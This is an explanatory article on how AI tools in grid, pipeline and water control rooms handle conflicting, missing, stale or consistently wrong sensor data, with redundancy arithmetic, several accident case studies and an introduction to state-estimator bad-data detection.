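# Safety of AI-supported infrastructure operations when sensors conflict or communications degrade

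## How a control room sees its system, and where AI comes in

Operators of power grids, gas and oil pipelines, water systems and dams work in control rooms that may be hundreds of kilometres from the equipment they run. They rarely see a valve or a transmission line directly and rely on measurements instead. Operational technology (OT) is the computers and devices that monitor and control physical equipment. The part operators use most is SCADA (supervisory control and data acquisition), which collects remote measurements and sends commands back. Grid operators monitor and steer the network with an energy management system (EMS), a larger set of programs around SCADA. The measurements and equipment states that arrive from the field are called telemetry.

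Telemetry is never perfect, because sensors drift, radio links fade, and technicians occasionally enter the wrong scaling factor. Control rooms dealt with these problems long before AI, and many of the best-documented failures that began with bad data involved only conventional automation. A growing number of AI programs now use the same telemetry to forecast, screen, explain or recommend. A stale pressure reading can therefore reach the operator as a forecast or advice that no longer looks like a reading.

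### From the sensor to the screen

Two example measurements are the power flowing on a high-voltage line, taken at a substation, and the pressure at the outlet of a water pumping station.

At the substation, instrument transformers scale the line's current and voltage down to levels that a meter can handle, and the meter computes the power in megawatts (MW). At the pumping station, a pressure transmitter converts the pressure into an electric current *I* between 4 and 20 milliamperes (mA), an old industrial convention. For a transmitter with a range of 0 to 10 bar,

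pressure = 10 × (*I* − 4) / 16 bar,

so 12 mA stands for 5 bar. The scale starts at 4 mA for a good reason. A cut wire gives 0 mA, which the formula turns into −2.5 bar, and the receiving device can reject that as impossible. The convention offers no protection against a transmitter that has drifted and sends a healthy-looking 12 mA when the true pressure is 6 bar.

The signal then goes to a remote terminal unit (RTU), a rugged on-site computer that turns it into a number. The RTU can attach a quality flag, a short code that travels with the value. Two common protocols, DNP3 and IEC 60870-5-104, include codes for values that are out of range, were entered by hand, or failed to update at the last attempt. The RTU can also attach a time stamp recording when it took the reading. Many routine readings travel without one, so the control centre stamps them on arrival, and the record does not show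 any delay on the way.

Many RTUs save capacity on the link by sending a new value only when it has changed by more than a set amount, called the deadband. With a deadband of 5 MW, a line flow that rises from 412 to 416 MW produces no message. A lack of messages can therefore mean a steady flow or a failed link, and the control centre has to poll the RTU from time to time to find out which.

The communications link may be optical fibre, microwave radio, a leased telephone line, a mobile network or a satellite. It adds delay and can drop messages or hold them up. Some values also pass through another company's control centre over the Inter-Control Center Communications Protocol (ICCP), which control centres use to exchange live data. A quality flag can disappear at each such handover if the next system has no matching code for it.

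In the control centre, SCADA writes the value into a database and compares it with alarm limits. The data in and around that database update at different rates. Phasor measurement units (PMUs) measure voltage and current angles against a precise common clock. They deliver data several times a second, while SCADA delivers data every few seconds and the archives that store process data do so every few minutes, according to *Artificial Intelligence and Machine Learning Applications in Modern Power Systems*. A program that combines the three may therefore mix values from different times. When an RTU stops answering, SCADA commonly keeps the last value and changes its flag. Software that reads the value but does not check the flag will treat the old value as current.

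On a grid, two more programs process data between SCADA and the operator. The state estimator fits one consistent picture of the grid to many imperfect measurements and estimates values for places without meters. Contingency analysis uses that picture to calculate what would happen if the grid lost a given line or generator now. The operator may no longer see the original reading, because the fitted value replaces it. If the estimator finds no solution, contingency analysis has to stop or use an older picture. Pipeline operators often have a similar tool, a hydraulic model that calculates pressures and flows along the pipe. A small water utility may have no such programs, so SCADA values go straight to the screen.

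The last step is the display, typically a diagram with numbers and a colour or letter for the quality flag. If the display leaves out the flag or the age of the value, the operator loses the information that the RTU added at the start, and a reading of 412 MW from fifteen minutes ago looks the same as a current one.

### Four ways for an input to be bad

A fault anywhere along this path appears to the receiving program or person as one of four conditions. The examples in the table are invented but ordinary.

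| Condition | Meaning | On a grid | In a water or gas system |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conflicting | The inputs cannot all be true. | One end of a line reports 412 MW leaving, the other 330 MW arriving. Losses explain only a few MW. | A pump's status is "off", yet the meter at its outlet shows 150 litres per second. |
| Missing | There is no usable value. | An RTU loses power, and every value from its substation drops out. | The wire from a pressure transmitter at a gas compressor station breaks. |
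| Stale | An old value is still on display or in use although no fresh measurement has replaced it. | The link failed at 14:05. At 14:20 the screen still shows 412 MW. | A reservoir level stays at 3.2 m on the screen while pumps fill the reservoir. |
| Wrong but consistent | The inputs are fresh and agree with one another, but not with the physical system. | A technician enters a wrong ratio for a new current transformer. Line flow and substation load both depend on it, so they match, and both are 20% too low. | Two gas pressure transmitters share one sensing tube. Ice plugs it, and both keep measuring the trapped pressure. |

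One condition can turn into another. A missing value becomes a stale one when SCADA keeps the last number and the flag gets lost. Once the real flow changes, the stale value starts to conflict with neighbouring readings, and somebody may notice. On a quiet night, when the flow barely changes, it can go unnoticed for hours and do no visible harm.

The conditions also differ in how they can be detected. A program can recognise a missing value on its own, and a stale one if the time stamp is accurate. Detecting a conflict requires comparing two inputs. Data that are wrong but consistent can be detected only with evidence from outside the set, such as an independent sensor, a crew on site, or a physical limit that the values violate.

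Bad inputs can get through a large grid operator's routine checks and remain for months. The Electric Reliability Council of Texas (ERCOT), which manages about 90% of the state's electric load, describes such problems in its white paper *Artificial Intelligence and Machine Learning* (2025). Its market validation team traced most pricing anomalies in the real-time market to erroneous inputs to the dispatch program, the optimisation that sets how much each power plant generates. A rule-based check looks for such anomalies, but some issues could escape it for more than six months. Neither the dispatch program nor the check is AI in the sense of a learned model. The faulty inputs came from various sources, so the six-month figure is not an estimate for sensor faults in particular.

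### Where operators use AI now

Forecasting is the AI use with the clearest operational record. The ERCOT white paper describes two machine-learning tools that ERCOT's staff already use. One forecasts how much charge the grid's batteries hold, in total and individually, and the other forecasts the demand of large flexible loads. Both forecast two hours ahead in five-minute steps, and a day and a week ahead in hourly steps, and update every hour. The main forecast is the simple average of seven models, most of them built from decision trees. A separate neural network gives an additional forecast for some extreme weather. Averaging reduces the effect of one model's errors, but it doesn't help if all seven receive the same wrong telemetry.

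Other utilities are also turning to AI. Utility Dive's *AI in the Power Sector* lists a partnership between Santee Cooper and Google on AI-driven forecasting. *Utilities turn to AI to manage rising power demand — from AI* (Wilden, 2026) reports that AI helps utilities forecast demand and decide which maintenance to do first, but that uneven outputs and outputs that nobody can audit hold back wider use. One expert told Wilden that most utilities "could not reconstruct what an AI system read, what it did and why". Knowing what the system read matters most when telemetry fails, because investigators otherwise cannot tell whether the model was bad or was a good model working from a stale reading.

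ERCOT's machine-learning tool for anomaly detection was probably not yet in routine use in August 2025. ERCOT counts anomaly detection among the techniques it has deployed, but in the detailed description in the same white paper, it describes the rule-based check as still in service and the machine-learning tool as in development. ERCOT says early results show the new tool is quicker and more efficient. The tool checks prices and dispatch inputs. A model that learns how telemetry from each source normally behaves and flags anomalies would be more directly relevant to sensor faults, but ERCOT lists that only as a potential use. ERCOT also describes much of its own data as incomplete, inconsistent and hard to access, and wants to make fixing this its top priority.

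There is less evidence for contingency screening and alarm summaries. CIGRE, the international association of power-grid engineers, surveyed 109 participants, 58 of them system operators, in late 2022 and early 2023 for its working group paper *The impact of the growing use of machine learning/Artificial Intelligence*. The group chose five use cases based on their maturity and the interest in them: renewable energy forecasting, congestion management, visual inspection, an assistant for alarms and reports, and dynamic security assessment, which checks whether the grid would stay stable after a disturbance. CIGRE says operators use *or can use* these applications, so a listed application may not be in operation. ERCOT names a related calculation, finding the cheapest dispatch that still survives a contingency, as a candidate for machine learning. Its current method is slow, which limits what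 ERCOT can study in real time.

Several AI efforts that sound operational are pilots or research. In a May 2026 press release, Air Space Intelligence (2026) announced AI decision support for the utility National Grid, backed by a state grant. The work starts with choosing where to connect new generation, planning for extreme weather, and mapping outages. Pacific Northwest National Laboratory and Amazon Web Services are testing aids for grid operators in the laboratory's own operations centre (AZoM, *PNNL Utilizes Neuro-Symbolic AI to Manage Rapid Data Center Loads*). *AI Is Usually Cast as a Grid Burden* (Larson, 2026) describes US Department of Energy funding for tools that would support operators in real time.

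ERCOT treats language-model assistants as a potential use of AI. *A Governance-Aware Large Language Model Orchestrated Agentic Digital Twin* (2026) proposes one for transmission control rooms, and *Orchestrating Power Grid Studies with Multi-Agent AI and MCP Servers* (2026) presents a first step towards agents that run grid simulations for a transmission operator's studies. According to *A-CPES* (2026), licensed dispatchers themselves still decide which problem to solve next, what to do when it has no solution, and how to turn a solution into switching orders.

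At least one utility claims to use AI that acts by itself. The head of the Dubai Electricity and Water Authority (DEWA) said that in 2025 it launched an AI controller that makes autonomous control possible for a gas turbine at its Jebel Ali complex (Saseendran, 2026, *Dubai's DEWA to deploy world's first AI virtual engineer for power network*). DEWA also uses AI to reduce losses in its water network, and it planned a "virtual engineer" for June 2026 to predict failures and recommend plant settings. All of this is the utility's own account. A turbine controller is also a special case, because its sensors are normally in the same plant and depend little on long-distance links.

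Nobody outside the utilities can say how complete this picture is. In September 2026, New York's Public Service Commission ordered the state's utilities to report on their AI twice a year, with the first reports due within 60 days. *New York to begin monitoring utilities' use of AI* (WXXI News, 2026) lists inspections, outage modelling and customer service as growing uses. A month later, Connecticut's attorney general asked for a review in his state because the extent of utilities' AI use there is not public (WSHU, *Tong calls for review of AI use by CT utility companies*, 2026). The petition covers gas and water as well as electricity (Keller, *Conn. AG, Advocate Want Utility Regulator To Probe AI Use*, 2026). AI can also arrive inside a product that a utility already owns. CSDET's *Artificial Intelligence in Energy Systems*, from Idaho National Laboratory, describes an analysis of how vendors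 build AI into SCADA and EMS software.

### How much authority the software has

Software in or near a control room can have one of three levels of authority. It can inform the person making a decision with a forecast, alarm or summary, recommend an action for a person to approve or refuse, or act on equipment without a person approving each action. The first two levels are decision support, and the third is closed-loop control. ERCOT's battery forecasts are at the first level, and DEWA's turbine controller, as the utility describes it, is at the third. In its *Market Insight*, the market-research firm Verdantix sees adoption speeding up in forecasting and planning but remaining limited in real-time autonomous control. The Electric Power Research Institute (EPRI) is preparing a risk framework for utility AI that covers autonomy levels and failure modes, according to T&D World's *EPRI Launches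 AI Risk Assessment Initiative for Electric Utilities*.

A product's level of authority depends on how its output is used, whatever the product is called. A forecast that feeds an automatic dispatch program without human review has more authority than the word "forecast" suggests. A screening program that only informs operators can still cause harm by leaving a dangerous contingency off its list, because operators will not ask about it.

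The same stale reading can illustrate how the levels differ. Suppose a reservoir overflows at 5.0 m and pumps raise the water in it by half a metre an hour. At 14:05, when the water is at 3.2 m, the link to the reservoir fails, but the link to the pumps still works. If the pumps keep running, the reservoir will overflow 3.6 hours later, at about 17:40.

A program that only informs operators keeps starting its forecast from 3.2 m. At 15:00 it predicts an overflow in 3.6 hours, and at 16:00 it still predicts one in 3.6 hours. The forecast is wrong, but an operator who remembers the earlier one may find this odd, and the pumps keep their settings until a person decides to change them.

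A program that recommends actions might use a stale reading of 3.2 m and propose at 16:00 to run the pumps for two more hours, because it calculates that the level will reach only 4.2 m. The level is actually near 4.2 m already, and two more hours of pumping will cause an overflow. Checking the advice against a screen that also shows 3.2 m won't reveal the error, so the operator's approval helps only if it rests on other evidence, such as how long the pumps have run or a phone call to the site.

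In a closed loop, the pumps keep running on the wrong level reading, so the reservoir can overflow without an operator believing that reading or even looking at it. The only remaining protection is safeguards that do not depend on the reading, such as a float switch in the reservoir that has its own connection to the pumps and stops them at 4.8 m.

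## When sensors disagree: voting, selection and shared faults

The float switch in the reservoir example helps because it measures the level separately from the stale reading. Designers of critical equipment apply the same idea when they install two or three sensors for one quantity and have a program, a relay or an operator choose among the readings. This protects well against the failure of one sensor but poorly against a fault they all share.

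Official investigators have documented several such failures in detail. None of the cases below involved AI, but an AI program that combines sensor readings depends on the same redundancy.

### How sensors fail

Suppose the true pressure in a water main rises from 5.0 to 6.0 bar over an hour. A faulty transmitter could misreport it in at least five ways.

| Fault | What the transmitter reports | Possible cause | What may reveal it |
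|---|---|---|---|
| Bias | 5.3 bar, rising to 6.3 bar | Wrong zero setting at calibration | Comparison with another sensor |
| Drift | An error that grows by 0.1 bar a month | Ageing parts | The same comparison, repeated over months |
| Stuck value | 5.0 bar throughout | Blocked sensing tube | The usual small fluctuations are missing |
| Spikes | Correct values, with brief jumps to 9 bar | Loose connection, corrupted message | The pressure cannot change that fast |
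| Wrong location | The exact pressure in a closed-off side pipe | Somebody rebuilt the pipework | The reading does not react when a pump starts |

A wrong scale factor resembles bias, except that the error grows with the measured value. A sensor in the wrong place is especially hard to detect because the instrument itself works and will pass a bench test.

### Why two sensors cannot settle a conflict

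Each reading is the true value *x* plus an error: *y*₁ = *x* + *e*₁ and *y*₂ = *x* + *e*₂. A program does not know *x*, so all it can do is compare the readings:

*y*₁ − *y*₂ = *e*₁ − *e*₂

Subtracting one sensor's reading from another's cancels the true value and leaves only the difference between their errors. If two sensors measuring the same pressure read 5.0 and 5.6 bar, at least one is wrong by 0.3 bar or more, but the readings don't show which one. The true pressure could be 5.0, 5.3 or 5.6 bar, for example.

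Comparing sensors doesn't reveal an error they all share. Two sensors that both read 0.6 bar too low will agree with each other, as will ten with the same error.

With only two sensors, a designer can have the system act on the safer reading. For example, to prevent an overflow, the pumps stop when either level sensor reaches the limit. This causes more false stops, since a fault in either sensor can trigger one. The method also works only when one reading is clearly safer. If a reservoir must not overflow but must also hold enough water for firefighting, neither the higher nor the lower reading is always safer, so someone needs other evidence to decide which to use.

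### Voting, median selection and physical models

A third sensor can settle the conflict if at most one of the three is wrong. In two-out-of-three voting, each sensor has its own limit switch, and the equipment stops when at least two switches trip. A single faulty sensor then can't cause a false stop or prevent a necessary one.

Controllers that need a number often use the median, the middle of the three readings. If the sensors report 4.0, 4.1 and 1.0 m, the median is 4.0 m. When one sensor is faulty, the median always lies within the range of the two healthy readings, however wrong the third is. The average in this example is only 3.0 m, because it includes a third of the faulty sensor's error. For a simple high-level limit, the median gives the same result as the vote, because it exceeds 4.8 m exactly when at least two sensors do.

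Many programs also exclude a sensor whose reading differs from the others by more than a set amount for longer than a set time. Tight limits exclude healthy sensors during fast changes, while loose limits let bad values through. Once a three-sensor system has excluded one sensor, there is no majority if the remaining two disagree.

A physical model can expose three stuck sensors that agree with one another. In the earlier reservoir example, the level should rise from 3.2 to 3.7 m in an hour. If the sensors still read 3.2 m, the residual, which is the measurement minus the model's prediction, is −0.5 m. But the model has errors too. If the assumed pump flow is 3% too high, the predicted rise is also 3% too high, and the gap between the predicted and actual levels widens as the pumps run. The check therefore works better for sudden changes than for slow drift. On a power grid, the state estimator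 applies residual tests to the whole network at once.

### The arithmetic of shared faults

Engineers can calculate the benefit of redundancy. Suppose a sensor's only job is to stop the pumps before an overflow. A dangerous undetected failure leaves it unable to do so, and nobody notices until the next test. Suppose also that such failures occur at a rate λ of 10⁻⁶ per hour, or about once in 114 years, and that technicians test and repair the sensor every year (*T* = 8,760 hours).

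At a time *t* after the test, the probability that the sensor has failed is about λ*t*. Averaged over the year, the probability that it is unavailable when needed is

λ*T* / 2 = 0.00438, or about 4.4 × 10⁻³.

Two-out-of-three voting fails when two sensors have failed. There are three possible pairs, so the probability at time *t* is about 3(λ*t*)². Its average over the year is

(λ*T*)² = 7.7 × 10⁻⁵.

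On paper, the two extra sensors make the protection 57 times better. But this assumes that the sensors fail independently. A common-cause failure is one fault that disables several supposedly independent devices at once, such as ice in a shared tube or the same calibration mistake on all three. Reliability engineers describe it with a share β of the failure rate. With β = 10%, the shared faults alone contribute

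βλ*T* / 2 = 4.4 × 10⁻⁴,

almost six times the whole figure for independent faults.

| Arrangement | Probability of failure when needed, independent faults | With a 10% shared part |
|---|---|---|
| One sensor | 4.4 × 10⁻³ (1 in 230) | 4.4 × 10⁻³ (1 in 230) |
| Two sensors, either can stop the pumps | 2.6 × 10⁻⁵ (1 in 39,000) | 4.6 × 10⁻⁴ (1 in 2,200) |
| Two sensors, both must agree to stop the pumps | 8.8 × 10⁻³ (1 in 110) | 8.3 × 10⁻³ (1 in 120) |
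| Three sensors, two must agree | 7.7 × 10⁻⁵ (1 in 13,000) | 5.0 × 10⁻⁴ (1 in 2,000) |

The last column uses the remaining 90% of the failure rate for the independent part. Three sensors are only about nine times better than one, and with a 10% shared part, no number of extra sensors can make the protection more than ten times better. In two-out-of-three voting, the shared part exceeds the independent part once β passes about 1.7%. Keeping the sensors separate can therefore improve protection more than adding another one.

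These formulas simplify those in part 6 of IEC 61508, the international standard for the functional safety of electronic systems. The standard's formulas also account for repair time and for failures that a device detects itself. Without self-detection and with negligible repair time, its two-out-of-three formula reduces to (1 − β)²(λ*T*)² + βλ*T*/2, the expression used for the table. An eight-hour repair would change the single-sensor result by about 0.2%.

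A β of 10% is the highest of four values in the standard's scoring scheme for sensors, so it describes poor separation. However, the 2010 edition multiplies β by 1.5 for two-out-of-three voting, which would raise the total here to about 7 × 10⁻⁴.

Neither version covers a sensor installed in the wrong place. Such a sensor can be useless from the first day, and an annual test of its electronics may not find the problem.

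### What happens when a program combines the readings

Programs that fuse sensors weigh the readings instead of counting votes. They range from the Kalman filter, a statistical method from the 1960s, to neural networks with hundreds of inputs. Shared errors limit them in the same way. If *n* sensors each have an error with standard deviation σ, and the correlation between any two errors is ρ, then the error of their average has the variance

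σ² × [1 + (*n* − 1)ρ] / *n*.

With ρ = 0, this variance shrinks towards zero as sensors are added. With any positive ρ, it never falls below ρσ². Suppose σ is 0.1 m and ρ is 0.5. A program that assumes independence will calculate a combined error of 0.058 m for three sensors, when the correct figure is 0.082 m. Adding sensors makes the underestimate worse. For a hundred sensors, the program will calculate 0.010 m, about a seventh of the correct 0.071 m.

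A model that learns how the sensors normally relate to one another can become very good at noticing when one departs from the rest, but it can still miss a fault they all share. If the training data contain no period in which all the sensors were wrong together, and no independent record of the true value, the model cannot learn from those data that sensors can agree and still be wrong.

### Taum Sauk: three level sensors on one loose support

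The Taum Sauk plant in Missouri stores energy by pumping water into a mountaintop reservoir and later releasing it through turbines. The upper reservoir had no spillway, so only level controls and operators could prevent the pumps from overfilling it. Operators ran the pumps remotely from a control centre at Bagnell Dam, and a programmable controller without AI handled automatic shutdown.

Early on 14 December 2005, the upper reservoir at Taum Sauk overflowed and its dam broke. The US energy regulator appointed three engineers to find the cause. In *Taum Sauk Upper Dam Breach*, Hendron, Ehasz and Paul (2006) traced the overflow to instruments that the owner, AmerenUE, had installed a year earlier.

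Three pressure transducers sat deep in the reservoir inside protective pipes. Each measured the pressure of the water above it, and the controller added the resulting depth to the transducer's assumed height. To avoid piercing a new liner, the installers attached the pipes to steel cables instead of anchoring them to the concrete. The supports came loose, and the pipes bent sideways, probably from the force of the pumped water. The upper ends of the transducer cables stayed fixed, so the bend pulled the transducers upwards. Each foot they rose lowered the reported level by a foot. This wrong-location fault affected all three transducers together because they shared a support.

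The controller used the average of the three transducers' readings. On 27 September 2005, two days after guards had seen water spill over the wall during a storm, staff found the water within four inches of the top while the controls showed an elevation of 1,596 feet. One transducer read a foot higher than the other two. Staff removed it from the average and added 0.4 feet to the other two readings.

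The sensor they removed may have been the most accurate of the three. If the three readings averaged 1,596 feet and one was a foot above the others, that one was about 1,596.7 feet, almost exactly the level of water four inches below the lowest part of the wall. But the e-mail that reports these figures also gives an average of 1,596.2 feet after the removal, and removing the highest reading cannot raise an average. The figures therefore cannot establish which sensor was right. Either way, two sensors on the same loose support were weak evidence against the third.

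In early October, staff saw the bent pipes and understood that the readings were too low. They lowered the final pump shutdown level from 1,596 to 1,594 feet and planned a repair, but had not made it by December. Water Power Magazine quotes the staff of Missouri's utility regulator, who called the breach "entirely avoidable" because the company had known for over two months that the sensors were unreliable.

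As a separate backup, two metal probes near the top of the wall were meant to stop the pumps when water touched them. At first, either probe could do so. A contractor later changed the logic so that both had to stay wet for a minute. AmerenUE believed this change was meant to prevent false trips on the low-level probes, and the contractor extended it to the high-level ones for consistency. In the table above, requiring both probes instead of either one makes failure about 340 times more likely if faults are independent, and 18 times more likely with a 10% shared part.

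The probes' height was a bigger problem than their logic. The upper probe sat at about 1,597.7 feet, higher than the tops of 33 wall panels, the lowest of which was at 1,597.0 feet, so water would pour over the wall before reaching the probe. Hendron and colleagues could not find out when or why somebody had raised the probes.

Two independent checks could have exposed the error. A gauge in the pipe at the power plant also indicated the reservoir level when the water was still. It was less precise than the transducers but had closely matched them early in 2005. On the morning of 13 December, it read 4.2 feet higher than they did at two different water levels.

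The second check was to compare the reported level with the pumping. That evening, the reported level stayed flat for about 12 minutes after the second pump started, although two pumps should have raised it by about 2 feet. The panel thought the transducers were most likely rising as fast as the water. When the last pump stopped at 5:15, the reported level was 1,593.7 feet, no higher than on many earlier days, but the true level was probably about 1,597.7 feet. The reservoir emptied in about 25 minutes, and the water ran through a state park and a campground.

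An AI model that received only the transducer readings would have had little evidence that they were wrong. If it had also received the pump flows and the power plant gauge readings, it could plausibly have found the conflict. It might also have noticed that the level readings became erratic from August onwards when both pumps ran, although most of the operators the panel interviewed recalled nothing unusual. But AmerenUE's staff already knew that the readings were low, so another warning would have helped only if it had led somebody to stop filling the reservoir so close to the top.

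### Qantas flight 72: spikes at the wrong interval

At Taum Sauk, the sensors gave wrong readings at the same time. Qantas flight 72, an Airbus A330 flying from Singapore to Perth on 7 October 2008, had two healthy units out of three, but the selection logic still accepted faulty data from the third.

The aircraft had three air data inertial reference units, which supply the flight control computers with values such as speed, altitude and angle of attack (the angle between the wing and the oncoming air). One unit began to send brief false values without marking them as invalid. According to Flight Safety Australia's *Beast in the machine*, an autopilot disconnected first, and false stall and overspeed warnings followed. Two minutes after the false values began, the flight control computers, which ran conventional software, pitched the nose down. The command lasted less than two seconds, and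 a milder one followed nearly three minutes later, according to FlightGlobal. The Australian Transport Safety Bureau's *In-flight upset* (2011) reports that at least 110 passengers and nine crew members were injured.

The computers had a filter for this kind of fault. They normally used the average of two units' angles of attack and compared both with the median of all three. When either differed too much from the median, they held the last good average for 1.2 seconds and then returned to live values. If the deviation lasted long enough, they rejected the unit. A single short spike ended before the 1.2 seconds had passed. But when a second spike came 1.2 seconds after the first, the computers returned to live values during it and acted on a false angle.

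The ATSB concluded that the unit had probably attached the label of one quantity to the value of another. An altitude labelled as an angle of attack appears as a spike even if the sensor measured the altitude accurately. Investigators knew of only three occurrences of this fault in over 128 million hours of operation of such units. They knew of only one case in which the design weakness led to a pitch-down command, in over 28 million flight hours on the A330 and A340.

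Airbus redesigned the algorithm so that incorrect data from any one unit would no longer affect it (ATSB, 2011). When Airbus developed the original software in the early 1990s, its safety assessment did not fully consider frequent spikes, according to official findings repeated in Aviation Safety Network's *Accident Airbus A330-303 VH-QPA, Tuesday 7 October 2008*.

The Boeing 737 MAX's MCAS software, also conventional automation, pushed the nose down in response to readings from a single angle-of-attack sensor, although the aircraft had two. False readings activated MCAS before the crashes of Lion Air flight 610 in 2018 and Ethiopian Airlines flight 302 in 2019, which together killed 346 people.

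The Qantas case is a reason to rely less on a long record of normal operation when judging the safety of an AI program that fuses sensors. The flaw had not appeared in tens of millions of flight hours because it was triggered by a particular pattern of input over time. Training data from those hours would have contained almost no examples of that pattern. A program that stores recent values needs tests with faults of different lengths and intervals, even if it handles each single spike correctly.

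### Merrimack Valley: regulators on an abandoned main

The gas explosions in Merrimack Valley, Massachusetts, began with accurate pressure readings from the wrong pipe. Columbia Gas of Massachusetts used regulator stations there to reduce the gas pressure from about 5 bar to about 0.03 bar before supplying homes. Each station had two mechanical regulators in series, without AI. The "worker" controlled the pressure, and the "monitor" was the backup. According to the Federal Register's *Pipeline Safety* (2020), a sensing line connected each regulator to a section of main downstream so that the regulator could respond to the pressure there.

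On 13 September 2018, a crew replacing an old cast-iron main with a plastic one closed off the old main shortly before 4 p.m. Both sensing lines of the Winthrop Avenue station, about half a mile away, still ended in that main.

In an intact loop, a regulator opens when the pressure falls and closes a little when it recovers. Here the pressure in the abandoned main kept falling, so both regulators kept opening. Because neither had a sensing line in the new main, where the pressure was rising, they opened fully and fed high-pressure gas into a system built for low pressure.

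The US National Transportation Safety Board's *Overpressurization of Natural Gas Distribution System, Explosions, and Fires in Merrimack Valley* (2019) describes fires and explosions that killed one person, sent 22 to hospital and damaged 131 buildings. The board named weak engineering management as the probable cause, because the company had abandoned a gas main without first moving the sensing lines. It also found that the system lacked adequate protection against overpressure.

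The station nevertheless complied with federal rules, which required that no single incident, "such as an explosion in a vault or damage by a vehicle", should disable both the regulator and its overpressure protection. It had two devices with two sensing lines, but closing one pipe gave both devices misleading readings.

The same kind of failure had occurred in El Paso in 1977, when a gas company isolated a section of main that contained the regulators' sensing lines, and the regulators overpressured the rest of the system. In 2015, Columbia Gas's parent company had warned that isolating a sensing line could cause a catastrophe. But the notice required consulting its regulator specialists only for digging within 25 feet of a station, and this crew was more than 2,000 feet away. After the accident, the NTSB recommended protecting such systems against any single operator error or equipment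 failure.

The company's control room in Ohio did have accurate readings. It recorded the pressure rise from 3:57 p.m. and received the first high-pressure alarm at 4:04. Two minutes later, the controller phoned a technician. Nobody in the control room could shut the gas off, because the SCADA system could only monitor pressures. A technician reduced the flow at Winthrop Avenue at about 4:30. A fusion program with access to the remote pressure points could have detected that their readings conflicted with the pressure sensed by the two regulators. To prevent the damage, it would also have needed a fast way to close a valve, or an independent device at the station that closed one automatically.

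### January 2019: a unanimous vote and a swinging grid

The last case combines a shared sensor fault with a feedback controller. On 11 January 2019, a steam turbine in Florida, controlled by conventional automation, caused power swings across the Eastern Interconnection, the synchronised grid that covers most of eastern North America. The North American Electric Reliability Corporation (NERC), which oversees grid reliability, published the investigation as *Eastern Interconnection Oscillation Disturbance* (2019).

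The plant measured the turbine's electrical output with three transducers, and its control system required two of the three signals to match. All three transducers received their voltage from the same voltage transformers, so when a connection on one of the three electrical phases failed, they all lost the same part of their input. Their signals still matched, and the false value passed the vote. According to NERC's *Oscillation Analysis Webinar* (2019), that value was two-thirds of the actual output. This is the expected result when one of three equally loaded phases drops out of the calculation.

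One of the turbine's controls compares incoming steam power with outgoing electrical power. If much more comes in than goes out, the turbine could overspeed, so the control closes valves that cut off steam. Its threshold was an imbalance of 20%. The false reading created an apparent imbalance of a third. The sequence then ran as follows:

1. The control closed the valves, and the turbine's real output dropped sharply.
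2. With both steam power and electrical output near zero, the apparent imbalance disappeared.
3. After a preset time, the control reopened the valves, and the output rose again.
4. The measurement was still a third too low, so the imbalance reappeared and the valves closed again.

Each cycle took about four seconds, almost the same period as a natural swing of the Eastern Interconnection that disturbances in Florida easily excite. The turbine's output swung by about 200 MW, and operators as far away as New England saw swings of about 50 MW. NERC notes that the natural swing was well damped, which reduced the danger. Even so, the oscillation appeared to gain energy until the plant disconnected the turbine, and the investigators could not fully explain why.

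That took 18 minutes. The operators could not see the one alarm that named the active control, and they tried to work out why the valves were moving. Eventually the superintendent had the turbine shut down. The plant had already seen spikes in measured output every few weeks since August 2018, but they were rare enough to look like an occasional loss of signal.

The plant already had an independent source of voltage measurements. Its protective relays used other voltage transformers, which worked normally throughout. Comparing the two sets of measurements could have exposed the fault, whereas a fourth transducer on the failed connection would have added another vote for the wrong value. An AI program that receives the three power signals also needs information about which of them share a transformer, a pipe or a clock, and a list of signal names usually does not include this.

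A controller, AI or otherwise, might guard against sensor faults by checking whether the measured value responds to the controller's actions. At Winthrop Avenue, this check could have revealed the fault, because the sensed pressure kept falling as the regulators opened. In Florida, the controller would have passed the check in every cycle, because closing the valves did remove the apparent imbalance, and only the repetition of the cycles revealed the fault. NERC recommended removing single points of failure from turbine controls, setting their timers to avoid the grid's natural swing periods, and considering an automatic shutdown of the unit if such an alarm persists.

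## How the grid's state estimator detects conflicting data, and when it cannot

Physical laws relate the measurements on a power grid, so they can be checked against one another even when no two meters measure the same thing. Power that flows into a substation has to flow out again, and the voltages at the two ends of a line determine the flow along it. The state estimator, which is conventional software without AI, uses these laws to compare each measurement with the others. An error it misses can carry into contingency analysis and any AI program that uses the estimator's output to rank contingencies or recommend switching.

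### Fitting one state to many measurements

A bus is a point in the network where lines, generators or loads connect. The voltage magnitudes and voltage angles at all buses together form the state *x*, from which a program can calculate every flow. A network with *N* buses has *n* = 2*N* − 1 state variables, because one angle serves as the zero point for the others. Each of the *m* measurements is then

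*zᵢ* = *hᵢ*(*x*) + *eᵢ*

Here *zᵢ* is the reading of meter *i*, *hᵢ*(*x*) is the value that the meter should show if the state is *x*, and *eᵢ* is the meter's error. The usual assumption is that the errors are independent and normally distributed, with a standard deviation σ*ᵢ* for each meter. Weighted least squares (WLS), the standard method, chooses the state with the smallest misfit

*J*(*x*) = Σ [*zᵢ* − *hᵢ*(*x*)]² / σ*ᵢ*²

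Dividing by σ*ᵢ*² gives accurate meters more weight. Because power flows depend on voltages in a nonlinear way, the program can't find the minimum in one step. It starts from a guess and corrects the state repeatedly by

Δ*x* = (*H*ᵀ*R*⁻¹*H*)⁻¹ *H*ᵀ*R*⁻¹ [*z* − *h*(*x*)]

Each entry of the matrix *H* is the rate at which one measurement changes with one state variable. *R* is a diagonal matrix of the σ*ᵢ*², and ᵀ marks a transposed matrix. When the corrections become negligible, the program has its estimate, *x̂*. If they never do, it has no valid solution.

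The residual for each meter is *rᵢ* = *zᵢ* − *hᵢ*(*x̂*). If the meters have only their ordinary errors, the misfit *J*(*x̂*) follows a chi-square distribution with *m* − *n* degrees of freedom, the number of measurements beyond the minimum. The chi-square test raises an alarm when *J* exceeds a limit that ordinary errors would exceed in only, say, 1% of runs. A suspiciously good fit therefore raises no alarm, as *Topology-Transferable Detection of Deep-Learning False Data Injection Attacks Through Residual-Energy Separation* (2026) points out.

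The misfit is a single number and does not show which meter is wrong. For that, the program divides each residual by the standard deviation it should have:

*rᵢ*ᴺ = |*rᵢ*| / √Ω*ᵢᵢ*, with Ω = *R* − *H*(*H*ᵀ*R*⁻¹*H*)⁻¹*H*ᵀ

The normalized residual for meter *i* is the absolute value of its residual divided by √Ω*ᵢᵢ*, where Ω is the covariance matrix of the residuals and Ω*ᵢᵢ* is its diagonal entry for that meter. The program flags the meter with the largest normalized residual as suspect if that residual exceeds a threshold, which *Power System Anomaly Detection and Classification* (2022) gives as 3. In the procedure that *Linear State Estimation and Bad Data Detection for Power Systems* (2020) describes, the program then removes that measurement, solves the problem again, and repeats until no normalized residual exceeds the threshold.

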